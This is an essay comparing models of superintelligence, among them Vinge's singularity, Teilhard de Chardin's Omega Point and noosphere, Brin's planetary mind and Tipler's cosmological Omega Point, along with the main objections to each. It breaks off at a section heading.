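# Models of superintelligence compared: Teilhard's Omega Point, Brin's planetary mind and their rivals

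## What is a model of superintelligence, and where does this comparison come from?

A superintelligence is a mind, or an organised system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who expect one think humanity will grow together into a single being. Others expect a machine that redesigns itself, or people whose brains and tools have improved so much that the word "human" no longer describes them well. A model of superintelligence is a detailed account of what such a mind would consist of, how it would come about and what would happen to humans once it existed.

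An exchange in 1998 put several of these models side by side. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had argued since the 1980s that technology would soon create minds greater than human minds, an event he called the singularity. Thousands of conversations followed, but most were unfocused. So the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. Then, from 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical human enhancement.

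One of the thirteen was the novelist David Brin, who placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. That tradition includes Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist who expected human minds to converge on a single personal centre, the Omega Point. Brin had never found this prospect appealing, at least in what he took to be the standard version, where one enormous being subsumes every individual and thinks one thought at a time. His novel *Earth* offers a variation he hoped readers would find more palatable, in which people stay individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness.

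Brin objects both to absorption, in which members of a collective mind stop being separate persons, and to a mind with only one train of thought. A collective mind could have either problem without the other. It might absorb its members and still think about a billion things at once, or keep them separate and make only one joint decision at a time. Brin also limits his remark to the "standard version", which leaves open whether Teilhard held the view Brin disliked.

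Vinge replied that Brin had discussed "several models of super-intelligence", Teilhard's and the one in *Earth*, and that the other comments contained more. Vinge also offered his own model by attaching a short 1996 essay about a worldwide system of reasoning nodes whose boundaries keep shifting.

Hanson had also invited three people who did not send comments: Frank Tipler, the physicist who reused the name Omega Point for a final state of the universe; Francis Heylighen, a theorist of the "global brain" that people and networked computers might form; and I. J. Good, the statistician who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. The symposium is therefore good evidence of how Vinge's critics saw the field, but not of how advocates of the rival models would have defended them. Eight of the thirteen comments appeared in print in 2013 as *A critical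 discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, a chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

### Two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in the same year (Bostrom, 1998). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest humans in almost every field, including scientific invention, wisdom and dealing with people. He left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. But he ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

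The first of those reasons causes a problem here. If a superintelligence has to be a single intellect, a planetary mind made of people qualifies only once someone has shown that it is one mind, which its critics doubt. Bostrom later used the term more loosely. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a "collective superintelligence" made of smaller intellects, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. The definition at the head of this section follows his later usage, so it requires breadth but not unity.

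Requiring breadth still excludes some candidates, such as firms. In a post collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), by Finney, Hanson and colleagues, another commentator, Damien Sullivan, argued that the singularity had in a sense already happened. He pointed out that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet firms build them, and that a chief executive with an ordinary human mind makes decisions based on superhuman amounts of prior processing. That seems right, and it shows that "more capable than any one person" is a low bar. But a firm can beat any individual at building airliners without coming near the best humans at most other intellectual work, so it falls short of superintelligence as defined here.

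"Singularity" has caused more confusion. Vinge used it to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence and the resulting change in how fast progress moves and how well people can understand it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to a remark John von Neumann made in the 1950s, but thought von Neumann meant only that ordinary progress was speeding up. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and expected that without it there would be more new technology than people would properly absorb.

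By 1998 Vinge had reduced the idea of the singularity to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would produce kinds of progress qualitatively harder to understand than past ones. He took the term by analogy with physics, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. Neither point requires anything to become infinite, and Vinge agreed with the commentator Peter McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness. He considered near-vertical progress, which Bostrom had treated as a separate claim, a plausible side effect. His stronger claim, that superhumans would be unknowable to us, drew more criticism than anything else in the symposium.

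This exasperated Hanson, who had hoped to pin down one definite thesis. He concluded in the email discussion that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." His complaint is fair if Vinge's two points are read as a forecast, since points that vague are hard to refute. But the vagueness is useful for comparing models, because the two points don't assume any particular kind of mind. Vinge (2007) made this explicit in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, writing that we might "create (or become)" the creatures who surpass us.

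### Four routes, and two ways of being superhuman

The 1993 essay describes four routes to such creatures. Someone may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, along with its users, may wake up as a superhuman entity. The interface between people and computers may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists may also find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Only the first route is what most people mean by artificial intelligence, since people are part of the result in the other three.

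The first three routes depend largely on better hardware. Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement in hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that window remain.

Five years later, in a post of 16 September 1998 that Finney and colleagues reproduce, Vinge added two scenarios to the list: systems made of very many small distributed processors, and "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of people and machines merging into a global superorganism. Vinge called it foolish to bet on the outcome, but ranked a very sudden transition through finely distributed systems first. He put no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Amplified human intelligence and Metaman tied for third. The ranking does not explicitly include a lone computer waking up in a laboratory.

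A model of superintelligence needs more than a route to it. The route "a network wakes up" doesn't specify whether the result is one mind or many, or whether the network's users remain separate people. It also doesn't specify what "superhuman" means, and Vinge drew a distinction on this point that is relevant to every model.

*Weak superhumanity* is human thought run faster. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each of the masters' days would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to plan, and sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. *Strong superhumanity* is more than extra speed. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be, and used a dog to illustrate the difference. At the same millionfold speed, a dog's mind would get through a thousand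 years in under nine hours, but presumably would not reach any human insight unless somebody cleverly rewired it first.

The distinction matters because an argument for the weak kind does not establish the strong kind. The philosopher Max More, one of the commentators, accepted that human-level machines could be sped up. But he argued that a superfast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would still have a limited imagination. He saw no reason to expect it to quickly discover how to build a better *kind* of mind, since human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not done so. The same caution applies to an upload, a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer. Vinge accepted that the most conservative form of uploading yields only weak superhumanity.

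Bostrom's later scheme has three forms of superintelligence, one more than Vinge's. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster; a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all; and a collective superintelligence improves by adding members or organising them better, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. Speed corresponds roughly to Vinge's weak superhumanity and quality to his strong superhumanity, but the collective form has no obvious equivalent in his scheme.

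Vinge did consider groups. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly reworded version of the same essay, Vinge (1993) expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at bandwidths far above speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and let their self-awareness grow or shrink to suit the problem. Whether such beings were one mind or a group would depend on how much their parts were communicating at the time. So the weak/strong distinction describes how a mind exceeds ours and leaves open how many minds there are. A model can be collective and weak, for instance, if it offers only a large number of human-grade thinkers working quickly together.

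### Superintelligence is one possible future among several

In his comment, Brin described three possible futures for civilisation, which Vinge quoted in full. It may achieve some form of singularity, or at least a shift to a higher and more knowledgeable society. It may destroy itself. Or it may retreat into a more traditional way of life that discourages the sort of exploration that leads to the other two.

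Vinge thought self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario", and suspected that the calm of the 1990s was a pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available. He added that if intelligent species reliably destroyed themselves, this would explain the absence of visible alien civilisations better than the singularity does. He pointed out that Brin's options overlap, because a singularity could destroy humanity as a side effect. Brin later split his first option, the singularity, into a positive and a negative version, which brought the total to four options.

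The list still omits the possibility that a society might keep trying to build greater minds and fail. Vinge ranked this second in 1998, and in 2007 he gave a talk on what might follow from it. The talk begins with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which ever larger software projects collapse, demand for faster hardware disappears, and hardware stops improving even though there may be no physical barrier. Most of the rest is about how humanity might fare over the thousands of years after that. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

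Brin thought a singularity highly likely, partly because, he said, the alternative is too awful to accept. He argued that as means of mass destruction spread, either sanity and wisdom spread quickly too or everyone is doomed. That is a reason to want a wiser civilisation, but it is little evidence that one will arrive.

### Putting the same questions to every model

Mitchell Porter's comment had a practical suggestion for sorting all this out. Gather the scenarios, look for the assumptions that divide them, turn each assumption into a question, and use the questions as the axes of a grid. Vinge liked the idea, though he noted that scenario work often gains from sticking to a small number of cases. Three questions separate the main models fairly well:

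- What is the mind made of?
- What process produces it?
- What becomes of people?

Teilhard's model and Brin's show why one question won't do. Both build the greater mind out of human beings, so the first question barely tells them apart. On Brin's reading the quarrel is entirely about the third. Vinge's waking computer and waking network differ at the first question already, since the network has people in it. On these answers the models fall into six families:

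- all humanity joined together
- a planetary layer of thought above separate persons
- a worldwide network
- one self-improving machine
- enhanced people
- a society of many artificial minds

These models come from different kinds of work, so it would be unfair to judge them all by the same standard. Teilhard wrote as a theologian who was also a scientist. A reader can ask whether his argument follows and whether its biology is true, but can hardly ask for a detailed technical design. Tipler's version is presented as physics, so measurements of the universe can refute it. *Earth* is a novel. It can show that a certain arrangement of minds is at least imaginable and coherent, but the arrangement's success in the story is no evidence that it would work in reality, because Brin chose the outcome. Vinge, who wrote both fiction and forecasts, joked that it is always safer to have a character make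 a claim.

A forecaster should give the reader dates and warning signs. Vinge gave a window of 2005 to 2030 and named several signs, including lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, and a shift in the largest computer systems from deterministic software engineering towards something more like biology. The absence of such signs would count against the forecast. The categories do overlap. Vinge's forecast relies on analogies with dogs and goldfish, and a theologian's claim about evolution is a scientific claim that has to be judged as one.

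Wishful thinking is a hazard for all of them. Vinge admitted that he came to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most fervent of the thirteen, argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge found this appealing but distrusted the appeal, because the same combination of claims has driven many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. He added that they are sometimes true.

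## How does Teilhard de Chardin's argument reach the Omega Point?

Teilhard (1881–1955) worked for many years in China, where he helped discover the Peking Man fossils. His Jesuit superiors would not let him publish his main writings on evolution, so *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), which he finished in Peking in 1940, came out only after his death. He asked readers to take the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", not as metaphysics or theology. *The Formation of the Noosphere*, a 1947 essay that is now a chapter of *The Future of Man*, added social and technical detail.

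Since he asked for the standard of science, it is fair to apply it and to notice where he stops meeting it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Matter has an inner side. People have experiences, and Teilhard calls this interior aspect the "within" of things. He argues that apparent exceptions in nature usually turn out to be strong cases of something universal. Radium looked like an oddity until physicists realised that every body radiates. So he infers that all matter has a within, though in atoms it is far too faint to notice.
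2. Consciousness rises with organised complexity. A crystal repeats one simple pattern, so it ranks low however large it grows. A living cell ranks higher, and an animal with a brain higher still. Teilhard holds that the better organised body always goes with the more developed mind.
3. Human thought forms a new layer over the Earth. An animal knows things, but a person also knows that he knows. Reflection lets people plan, communicate and pass on what they learn, and this produces the noosphere. It also changes the pattern of evolution. Other groups of animals keep branching into separate species, whereas human populations kept mixing and stayed one.
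4. A finite globe presses people together. On an endless plain humanity could have spread out for ever, and thought would have stayed thin. On a sphere, people who keep spreading eventually meet. Growing populations, railways, aircraft and radio then bring every group within reach of every other.
5. The convergence needs a centre. Evolution has so far raised consciousness by uniting simpler things into more complex ones, so Teilhard expects the union of human minds to raise it again. At the limit, humanity as a whole reflects on itself, as single human beings once began to do. Since the highest consciousness we know is personal, he thinks the point of convergence must be personal too. He names it Omega.
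6. The centre already exists, and it is God. Omega could not attract anyone now, or save anything from death, if it were only a future product of evolution.

Teilhard's claims that human beings spread, mix and run into each other are observations, and they hold up well. In his introduction to the English edition, the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley contrasted the one human species with about 8,500 species of bird. The link between complexity and consciousness is also, loosely, an observation when it concerns animals. But Teilhard has no independent measure of either, which makes it easy to rank creatures by how conscious they seem and then call the highest-ranked ones more complex. Huxley thought it might be safer to call complexity a precondition of mental evolution than its cause.

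Teilhard extrapolates the universal "within" from a single case. As he says himself, physicists could not ignore radium because they could measure its activity, but nobody has measured the inner life of an atom. Some properties also begin only at a certain level of organisation. A single water molecule, for example, is not wet. *Science Survey* reported at the time a deeper objection from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, then a priest. He argued that Teilhard attacked Descartes' conclusions while keeping his assumptions, and so started from a misunderstanding of the human mind.

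The step to a single centre is a much bigger extrapolation. Teilhard wrote in 1947 that "every cone has an apex," but this assumes that human history is shaped like a cone, which is what he needs to show. A trading system can grow denser for centuries without acquiring a centre, and crowding can just as well produce rival blocs.

Teilhard's argument has become theology by the point where he claims that Omega already exists. In the epilogue to *The Phenomenon of Man*, he admits that he would probably never have ventured the hypothesis if his faith had not already given him both its model and its living reality. He then offers Christianity's practice of universal love and its power to grow as confirmation of Omega. This confirmation is weak because the hypothesis also came from his Christian faith. *The Cosmo-Mystic* documents that in later essays he identified the Omega of evolution outright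 with the Christ of revelation.

### The four attributes of Omega

Teilhard gives Omega four attributes, and he reaches them by asking what a centre would need in order to unite persons for good.

- *Autonomy.* Omega is a centre in its own right. If it were a blend of its members, they would have to dissolve in order to form it.
- *Actuality.* Omega exists now. Love weakens with distance, and much more with distance in time, so an ideal that lay wholly in the far future could not hold people together.
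- *Irreversibility.* Omega cannot decay. Civilisations end, and so will the Earth. Teilhard thinks humanity would go on strike if it came to believe that all its work would vanish.
- *Transcendence.* Omega stands outside time and space as well as at the end of evolution. If it merely rested on evolution, like the tip of a pyramid, it would fall when the base gave way.

Teilhard's reasons for thinking Omega is actual and irreversible concern what people need, which is poor evidence that Omega exists. Belief in a loving Omega might unite people even if it were false. People also work hard for things they know will not last, as doctors do when they save patients who will eventually die. Teilhard could defend the weaker claim that a civilisation without any hope of a future would lose much of its drive, but this prediction about morale is no evidence that Omega exists.

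Omega's attributes make clear that it is God rather than something humanity builds. The mature noosphere is the collective mind that humanity does build, and it finally joins Omega. Teilhard compares this mind to a "super-consciousness", and it is the part of his picture that could count as a superintelligence.

### Machines, networks and a "super-Brain"

The 1947 essay treats humanity as a body and describes three of its organs. The first consists of education, libraries and law, which serve as another system of heredity and carry far more than genes could. The second consists of machines. Each new invention depends on all the existing ones, so together they form "a single gigantic network girdling the earth". The third is a brain. Teilhard points to radio and television, which already link everybody in a shared awareness, and to electronic computers, which handle hundreds of thousands of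 signals a second and speed up research.

When machines put people out of work, economists try to find them new jobs in industry, which Teilhard considers a biological absurdity. He argues that machinery frees the mind, as the body's automatic functions do. He wants the spare energy to go into research, which he expects to become humanity's main occupation.

Some of this reads like a description of the internet, but Teilhard adds two reservations. Unlike brain cells, the units of the collective brain are people who each think, and he admits that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness has yet appeared. His evidence for the collective brain is that no one person could have produced the idea of the atom or of evolution, and that everyone now thinks with these ideas. Like Damien Sullivan's example of the Boeing 747, this shows that groups achieve more than individuals, but not that a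 group has a mind. In the essay, computers help people to think, and Teilhard does not predict that they will become thinkers themselves.

The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used "noosphere" differently from Teilhard, to mean the stage at which human reason and labour become a geological force that reshapes the planet. His version does not depend on matter having an inner side or on an Omega. Teilhard points out in a footnote that he and Vernadsky also used "biosphere" differently, with Vernadsky meaning the zone that contains life and Teilhard the layer of living substance itself.

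Huxley accepted Teilhard's idea of convergence but not its supernatural elements. He looked forward to a single "interthinking" humanity with a common pool of knowledge and the social equivalents of sense organs and a brain, and he wanted a high degree of variety within it. He suggested treating Omega as a new mode of organisation that people cannot yet imagine beyond, and not necessarily as a final state. This idea is closer to Vinge's singularity than anything in Teilhard's theology is. Robert Wright and Francis Heylighen later developed their own secular accounts.

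### Does union absorb persons?

Brin later objected that individuals would be absorbed into the whole, but Teilhard already had an answer in his principle that "union differentiates". In his view, the parts of any organised whole, whether cells, citizens or minds, become more fully themselves. He rejects the kind of pantheism in which persons merge with the All like a drop in the ocean. He insists that each consciousness stays aware of itself in Omega and becomes more distinct from the others as it draws closer to them.

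The principle depends on Teilhard's distinction between individuality and personality. Individuality is separateness, and egoists who cultivate it diminish themselves. Personality is what makes someone a unique centre of experience, and it grows through contact with other people, so a hermit may have strong individuality but little personality.

The charge of absorption is therefore unfair as a description of what Teilhard believed. Brin's other complaint, about a mind with only one train of thought, has more support in the text. Teilhard expects a closed system in which each member "sees, feels, desires and suffers for itself the same things" as all the others at the same time, and he describes "a single unanimous reflection". The words "for itself" keep the members numerically separate, but if they all want the same things at the same moment, it's hard to see how they are growing more distinct.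 Huxley, a friend and admirer, thought that Teilhard sometimes seemed to welcome the merging of human variety. *Teilhard de Chardin and our Time* is sceptical of the "zealous efforts" to show that his pantheistic-sounding statements were really Christian.

The biological analogy also has a problem. Cells in a body differentiate into muscle, nerve and other types, but they lose most of their independence in the process, and the body destroys many of those that stop functioning as part of it. Ant castes also differ from each other. So the analogy supports the claim that parts of a whole can differ in function, as they do in an army, but not that they will remain free. Teilhard's other examples, lovers and teams, are better evidence, since many people feel more themselves in a good marriage. But such groups are small, and their members can leave and usually chose to join.

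Teilhard knew that most unions don't work like this. He wrote the book while Communism and National Socialism were organising people by the million, and he said they had produced "the crystal instead of the cell". He thought this was because people had united around material interests, which touch only the surface of a person. Real union, he argued, has to join people "centre to centre", through love. In practice, members would presumably have to join freely, deal with each other as whole persons, and remain able to disagree, keep things private and withdraw. The last three conditions are not on Teilhard's list.

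Teilhard offers a mechanism of a kind. Compression and communication bring people into contact, love turns contact into union, and Omega makes universal love possible by making the universe personal, since nobody can love an anonymous number. This gives people a motive to unite but no institutions for doing so. It doesn't explain how eight billion people would settle a dispute, or what would stop an organiser from calling obedience love. *The Directions and Conditions of the Future* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1948) returns to the danger that unification without inner cohesion would end in a cold, mechanised world.

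Teilhard's practical programme makes the gap more worrying. It includes organised research, a new science of man, the meeting of science and religion, and "a nobly human form of eugenics" that would extend from individuals to society. He doesn't specify who would run the eugenics or what would happen to people who refused.

### Two endings

Teilhard dismisses the possibility that humanity might end early. Comets, microbes and war could all destroy it in theory, but he says there are "higher reasons" for being sure they won't. Thought has arisen only once on Earth, he argues, so the loss of humanity would make the universe absurd. He also thinks a move to other planets is too unlikely to dwell on. He therefore expects humanity to develop on Earth for a long time, possibly several million years, and then to reach one of two endings.

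In the harmonious ending, science has conquered disease and hunger, hatred has faded, and the noosphere converges in peace. In the divided ending, evil grows alongside good, and some of the powers released by unification are put to bad uses. The noosphere splits over whether to accept Omega, and only the part that accepts it crosses over to it. Teilhard says the harmonious ending fits his theory better, while the divided one fits traditional Christian apocalyptic thought better. In both, mind detaches itself from the planet, so neither ending leaves a stable society on Earth.

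Teilhard's divided ending supports his claim that the Omega Point does not absorb individuals, because it allows people to refuse. It also shows that he did not think progress would automatically make people good.

In the main text, Teilhard writes that humanity must reach its goal "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". In the postscript he is more careful and denies that success is inevitable or certain. He suggests there that large numbers improve the odds, since more people means more lucky discoveries and fewer uncorrected errors. That is reasonable if people try things independently, but he predicts that humanity will become one closely connected system, whose members can all make the same mistake at once.

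### The main objections

The most famous attack came from the biologist Peter Medawar (1961), who reviewed *The Phenomenon of Man* and called most of it "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits". He thought Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had thoroughly deceived himself. Medawar opened with a collection of the book's aphorisms, including the claim that the best guarantee of a thing's happening is that it appears to us "vitally necessary". Teilhard uses the same reasoning to rule out an early end for humanity and to argue that Omega can't decay, so a reader who rejects it must also reject much of his argument for Omega.

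The theologian Charles Raven defended Teilhard and was deeply offended by Medawar's review. According to *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer*, this was probably because Medawar refused to take Teilhard's intellectual standing seriously. Since standing can't fix a flawed argument, a better defence is that parts of the book hold up without the rest. Wikipedia's *The phenomenon of man* (2019) quotes the evolutionist David Sloan Wilson, who finds the book "scientifically prophetic in many ways" and regards one of his own books as an update of it. His view seems fair for the account of human convergence, but this defence means giving up the claim that the whole book is a scientific treatise.

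Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made a milder criticism in a 1960 review that appears in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). He objected that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm, and he took this as a sign that Teilhard had avoided the decisive issues.

#### Evolution has no built-in direction

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in present conditions, which is sometimes the simpler design, as with parasites that lose organs they no longer need. Teilhard relied on "orthogenesis", a prescribed orientation that offsets chance in heredity. Huxley conceded that biologists might find too little in the book about genetics and natural selection. The fossil record can also be explained without a drive towards complexity. Life began near the simplest form that works, so undirected change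 had more room to add complexity than to lose it. The maximum complexity of organisms can therefore increase over time while most organisms remain microbes.

The best reply attributes the direction to culture rather than biology. Teilhard de Chardin argued in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* that evolution had entered a new phase with human society. People, unlike genes, can pursue goals, so convergence might have a direction because people give it one. On this view, the human half of Omega is a project that people can abandon.

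#### Entropy

Every process that builds something also degrades some energy into a form that can do no further work. Teilhard states this law and compares the physical universe to a rocket that rises only to go out. The law still allows order to increase on Earth, because sunlight powers life and the total disorder of the Sun and Earth together goes up. But this explains growth only while the energy lasts, and Teilhard wants permanence.

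Teilhard divides energy into two components. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others of equal complexity and corresponds to what physicists measure, while "radial" energy draws it towards greater complexity. When a person dies, the radial part escapes to Omega. Teilhard concedes that the total energy of the universe therefore increases, which appears to contradict the conservation law. He replies that the increase becomes noticeable only in highly conscious things, such as people and societies, but no measurement supports this physical claim. He could still argue consistently that God stands outside the universe and so escapes thermodynamics, though that argument is theological. Frank Tipler later tried to argue for the Omega Point using cosmology.

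#### The Holy Office

Teilhard was in trouble with the Church by 1925, when he lost his teaching post in Paris after lectures connecting original sin with evolution, as *Teilhard, Original Sin, and the Six Propositions* recounts. Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* (1962) explains that by 1950 Pius XII allowed Catholic scientists to investigate the evolution of the human body, but they still had to believe that God creates the soul directly. That belief is hard to reconcile with a theory in which mind grows gradually out of matter.

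On 30 June 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal office, issued a formal warning, the *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ* (1962). It set aside the scientific questions and found ambiguities and "even serious errors" that offended Catholic doctrine. When some newspapers read a cardinal's 1981 letter as a retreat from the warning, the Holy See Press Office responded with a communiqué, *Teilhard de Chardin* (1981), and the warning remained in place.

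Teilhard's best defence is his claim that souls become one with God through love and not by turning into God. He called this view "essentially orthodox and Christian". Some senior Catholics came to admire him. The Carmelite Library's *FOUND Warning against Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* (2017) notes that Pope Benedict XVI acclaimed his visionary writing. The dispute over whether his theology is Catholic has no bearing on whether human minds will converge.

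### Was Teilhard an early transhumanist?

In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008), the philosopher Eric Steinhart links Teilhard to transhumanism. He points out that Teilhard favoured genetic engineering, welcomed computers, expected a global communications system and thought that humanity would pass into a superhuman state. He also traces Teilhard's influence through Tipler to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and complains that histories of transhumanism mostly ignore Teilhard. The case for shared themes is strong, because Teilhard wanted people to take charge of their own evolution and wrote of thought perfecting "the thinking instrument itself".

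The case is weaker on doctrine, because Steinhart changes much of it. He considers the idea that all matter has a mind obsolete, so he replaces consciousness with computation: as matter organises itself, more powerful computers appear. This is easier to defend, but it leaves out the consciousness Teilhard was tracing, since one machine can out-compute another without having any inner life. Steinhart also writes that individual humans will "fuse into a single super-mind", the reading Teilhard worked hardest to exclude, although Steinhart's later reconstruction keeps persons distinct as separate programs. He also admits that the inevitability is hard to defend. The most anyone can claim is some probability that a civilisation gets that far.

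Steinhart says Teilhard was "almost surely" the first to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity. Steinhart matches Kurzweil's version, in which rapid change merges people with their machines, to the birth of the noosphere rather than to Omega. Teilhard's own critical point comes later, and Steinhart identifies it with the *parousia*, the return of Christ at the end of history.

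Teilhard's Omega Point resembles Vinge's singularity in that both are thresholds we can't see past, but they are otherwise different events. Vinge expected the singularity within decades, whereas Teilhard allowed millions of years for convergence. Vinge's superhumans are products of technology and might be hostile or indifferent to us, while nobody makes Omega, and it is loving by definition. History continues after the singularity, perhaps too fast for people to follow, but Teilhard's convergence ends life on Earth. A single laboratory could cause a singularity while the rest of humanity stayed as divided as ever, whereas on Teilhard's account people can reach Omega only together and only by consent.

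## Can physics supply an Omega Point?

Teilhard wanted a final unity that nothing could undo, and he had to go beyond physics to get it. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler believed physics could supply it. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), he and the cosmologist John Barrow discussed four principles that connect the universe to the observers in it. The weakest is almost a truism: since we exist, the universe must be one in which we could have evolved. The boldest, their Final Anthropic Principle, is that intelligent information processing must arise and will then never die out. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this principle took them "out of science altogether".

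Tipler then asked what kind of universe would let life last for ever. He presented his answer to theologians in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989) and expanded it into a bestseller, *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

In Tipler's scenario, our descendants, who by then are machines, spread from the Earth through the galaxies. After roughly a billion billion years, the universe stops expanding and starts to collapse. Soon afterward, life occupies the whole universe and begins to steer the collapse so that its computers can run faster and faster. The universe ends at a definite moment, the Omega Point, but its inhabitants have infinitely many thoughts before then. Like Teilhard, Tipler has everything converge on one point, but his machines get there by engineering, without needing love or consent.

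### Infinitely many thoughts in a finite time

Suppose the universe ends at time T, and at any earlier time t its computers carry out c/(T − t) steps per second, for some constant c. The total number of steps since time zero is then c·ln(T/(T − t)). This is about 2.3c with a tenth of the time left, 4.6c with a hundredth left, and 6.9c with a thousandth left. Each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, the total grows by another 2.3c. Because this can happen any number of times before T, the total grows without limit.

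The total grows very slowly, though. To complete a million times c steps, the computers must run until the fraction of time left has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point. Unlimited speed also doesn't guarantee an unlimited total. At a rate of c/√(T − t), the computers would still become infinitely fast at the end, but they would never complete more than 2c√T steps.

The formula c/(T − t) is only an illustration. Tipler states the requirement in terms of energy. Storing a bit of information irreversibly requires a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. So life needs enough power that power divided by temperature, added up over all the remaining time, is infinite. As a universe collapses, its temperature rises towards infinity. Each bit therefore requires more energy than the last, and the power supply has to grow even faster than the energy needed per bit.

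Tipler measures the length of a life in thoughts and experiences instead of seconds. He argues that a person who has thought or experienced ten times as much as someone else has, in the sense that matters, lived ten times as long. The physicist David Deutsch agrees in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), and points out that people with one second left on the clock would have no reason to relax, because subjectively nearly all of their lives would still be ahead of them. But a computer with fixed memory has only so many possible states, so if it ran for ever it would start repeating itself. Tipler therefore also requires memory to grow without limit, so that there can always be something new to think.

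### What the universe has to provide

The scheme depends on four physical assumptions:

- *Recollapse.* The universe must stop expanding and fall back. This supports everything else, since the collapse supplies both the energy and the final point. Tipler argues that in a universe that expands for ever, the parts of a civilisation would eventually drift too far apart to work together.
- *No horizons.* A horizon is a limit beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer. Horizons appear in most collapsing universes, and they would cut a mind spread through space into pieces. Without them, every part can exchange signals with every other right up to the end. On a definition that Tipler took from the mathematician Roger Penrose, this is exactly what makes the end a single point.
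- *Usable energy.* This supports the infinite number of steps. Heat can't drive an engine unless one place is hotter than another, so an even collapse would be useless. Tipler wants the universe to flatten like a squashed ball. Radiation then becomes hotter along the short direction than along the long ones, and life can draw energy from the difference.
- *Machinery that survives the heat.* Something has to store the information and do the computing after ordinary matter has gone. Without it the energy is there but nobody can use it.

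Flattening also helps with horizons. If the universe shrinks by a factor of about 70 in one direction but not in the other two, light has time to travel once around it in that direction. The collapse then has to switch to a second direction, then a third, and repeat the cycle infinitely many times. The physicist Charles Misner had proposed such a sequence for the beginning of the universe, but abandoned it as wildly improbable. Tipler answers that intelligent life will make it happen. The collapse is chaotic, so small pushes in the right places have enormous effects, but life has to act across all of space to apply them. Deutsch adds that life has to keep inventing better ways to do this, and that everyone will die if it fails even once to improve its computers in time.

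Tipler considers the result a person because the total system, which he calls the "universal mind", could easily run a subprogram that passes the Turing test by conversing like a human. That seems a poor reason, since a company doesn't become a person by having an articulate spokesman. Deutsch describes the inhabitants as a society of people who argue, make mistakes and correct them. He also denies that anyone exists at the Omega Point itself, so saying that it "knows" a fact means only that some finite being learns the fact before the end and nobody later forgets it. Tipler replies that limits can be real, and gives the square root of 2, a limit of fractions, as an example. But this example doesn't show that a limit can know anything.

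### Could anything compute in that heat?

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's book in *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The philosopher Graham Oppy quotes the review in *Colonising the Galaxies*, including its main physical objection. The rising temperature would tear apart molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, and Ellis thought this would make it impossible to store complex information reliably or process it in a controlled way.

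Tipler anticipated this problem and proposed in his book that the information be moved out of matter and into waves that fill the universe and are confined by it. Deutsch concedes that near the end only elementary particles and gravity would be left to build with, in exotic quantum states that may or may not exist. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity to find out. Ellis's objection therefore holds for every kind of computer anyone knows how to describe, and Tipler's proposal would need a kind that is still unknown.

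Ellis and a colleague, David Coule, also raised a more technical objection based on the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region can hold. The limit shrinks with the size of the region, so they argued that the information in a universe shrinking to nothing must fall to zero, whereas Tipler needs it to become infinite. In *Genesis*, Tipler replied that this form of the bound can't apply to a whole collapsing universe without horizons. If it did, the total entropy would have to start falling at energies far below those where known physics breaks down, in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. This is a serious answer, but it only removes a limit on the information, and Tipler still needs a physical means of storing it.

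### Will the universe recollapse?

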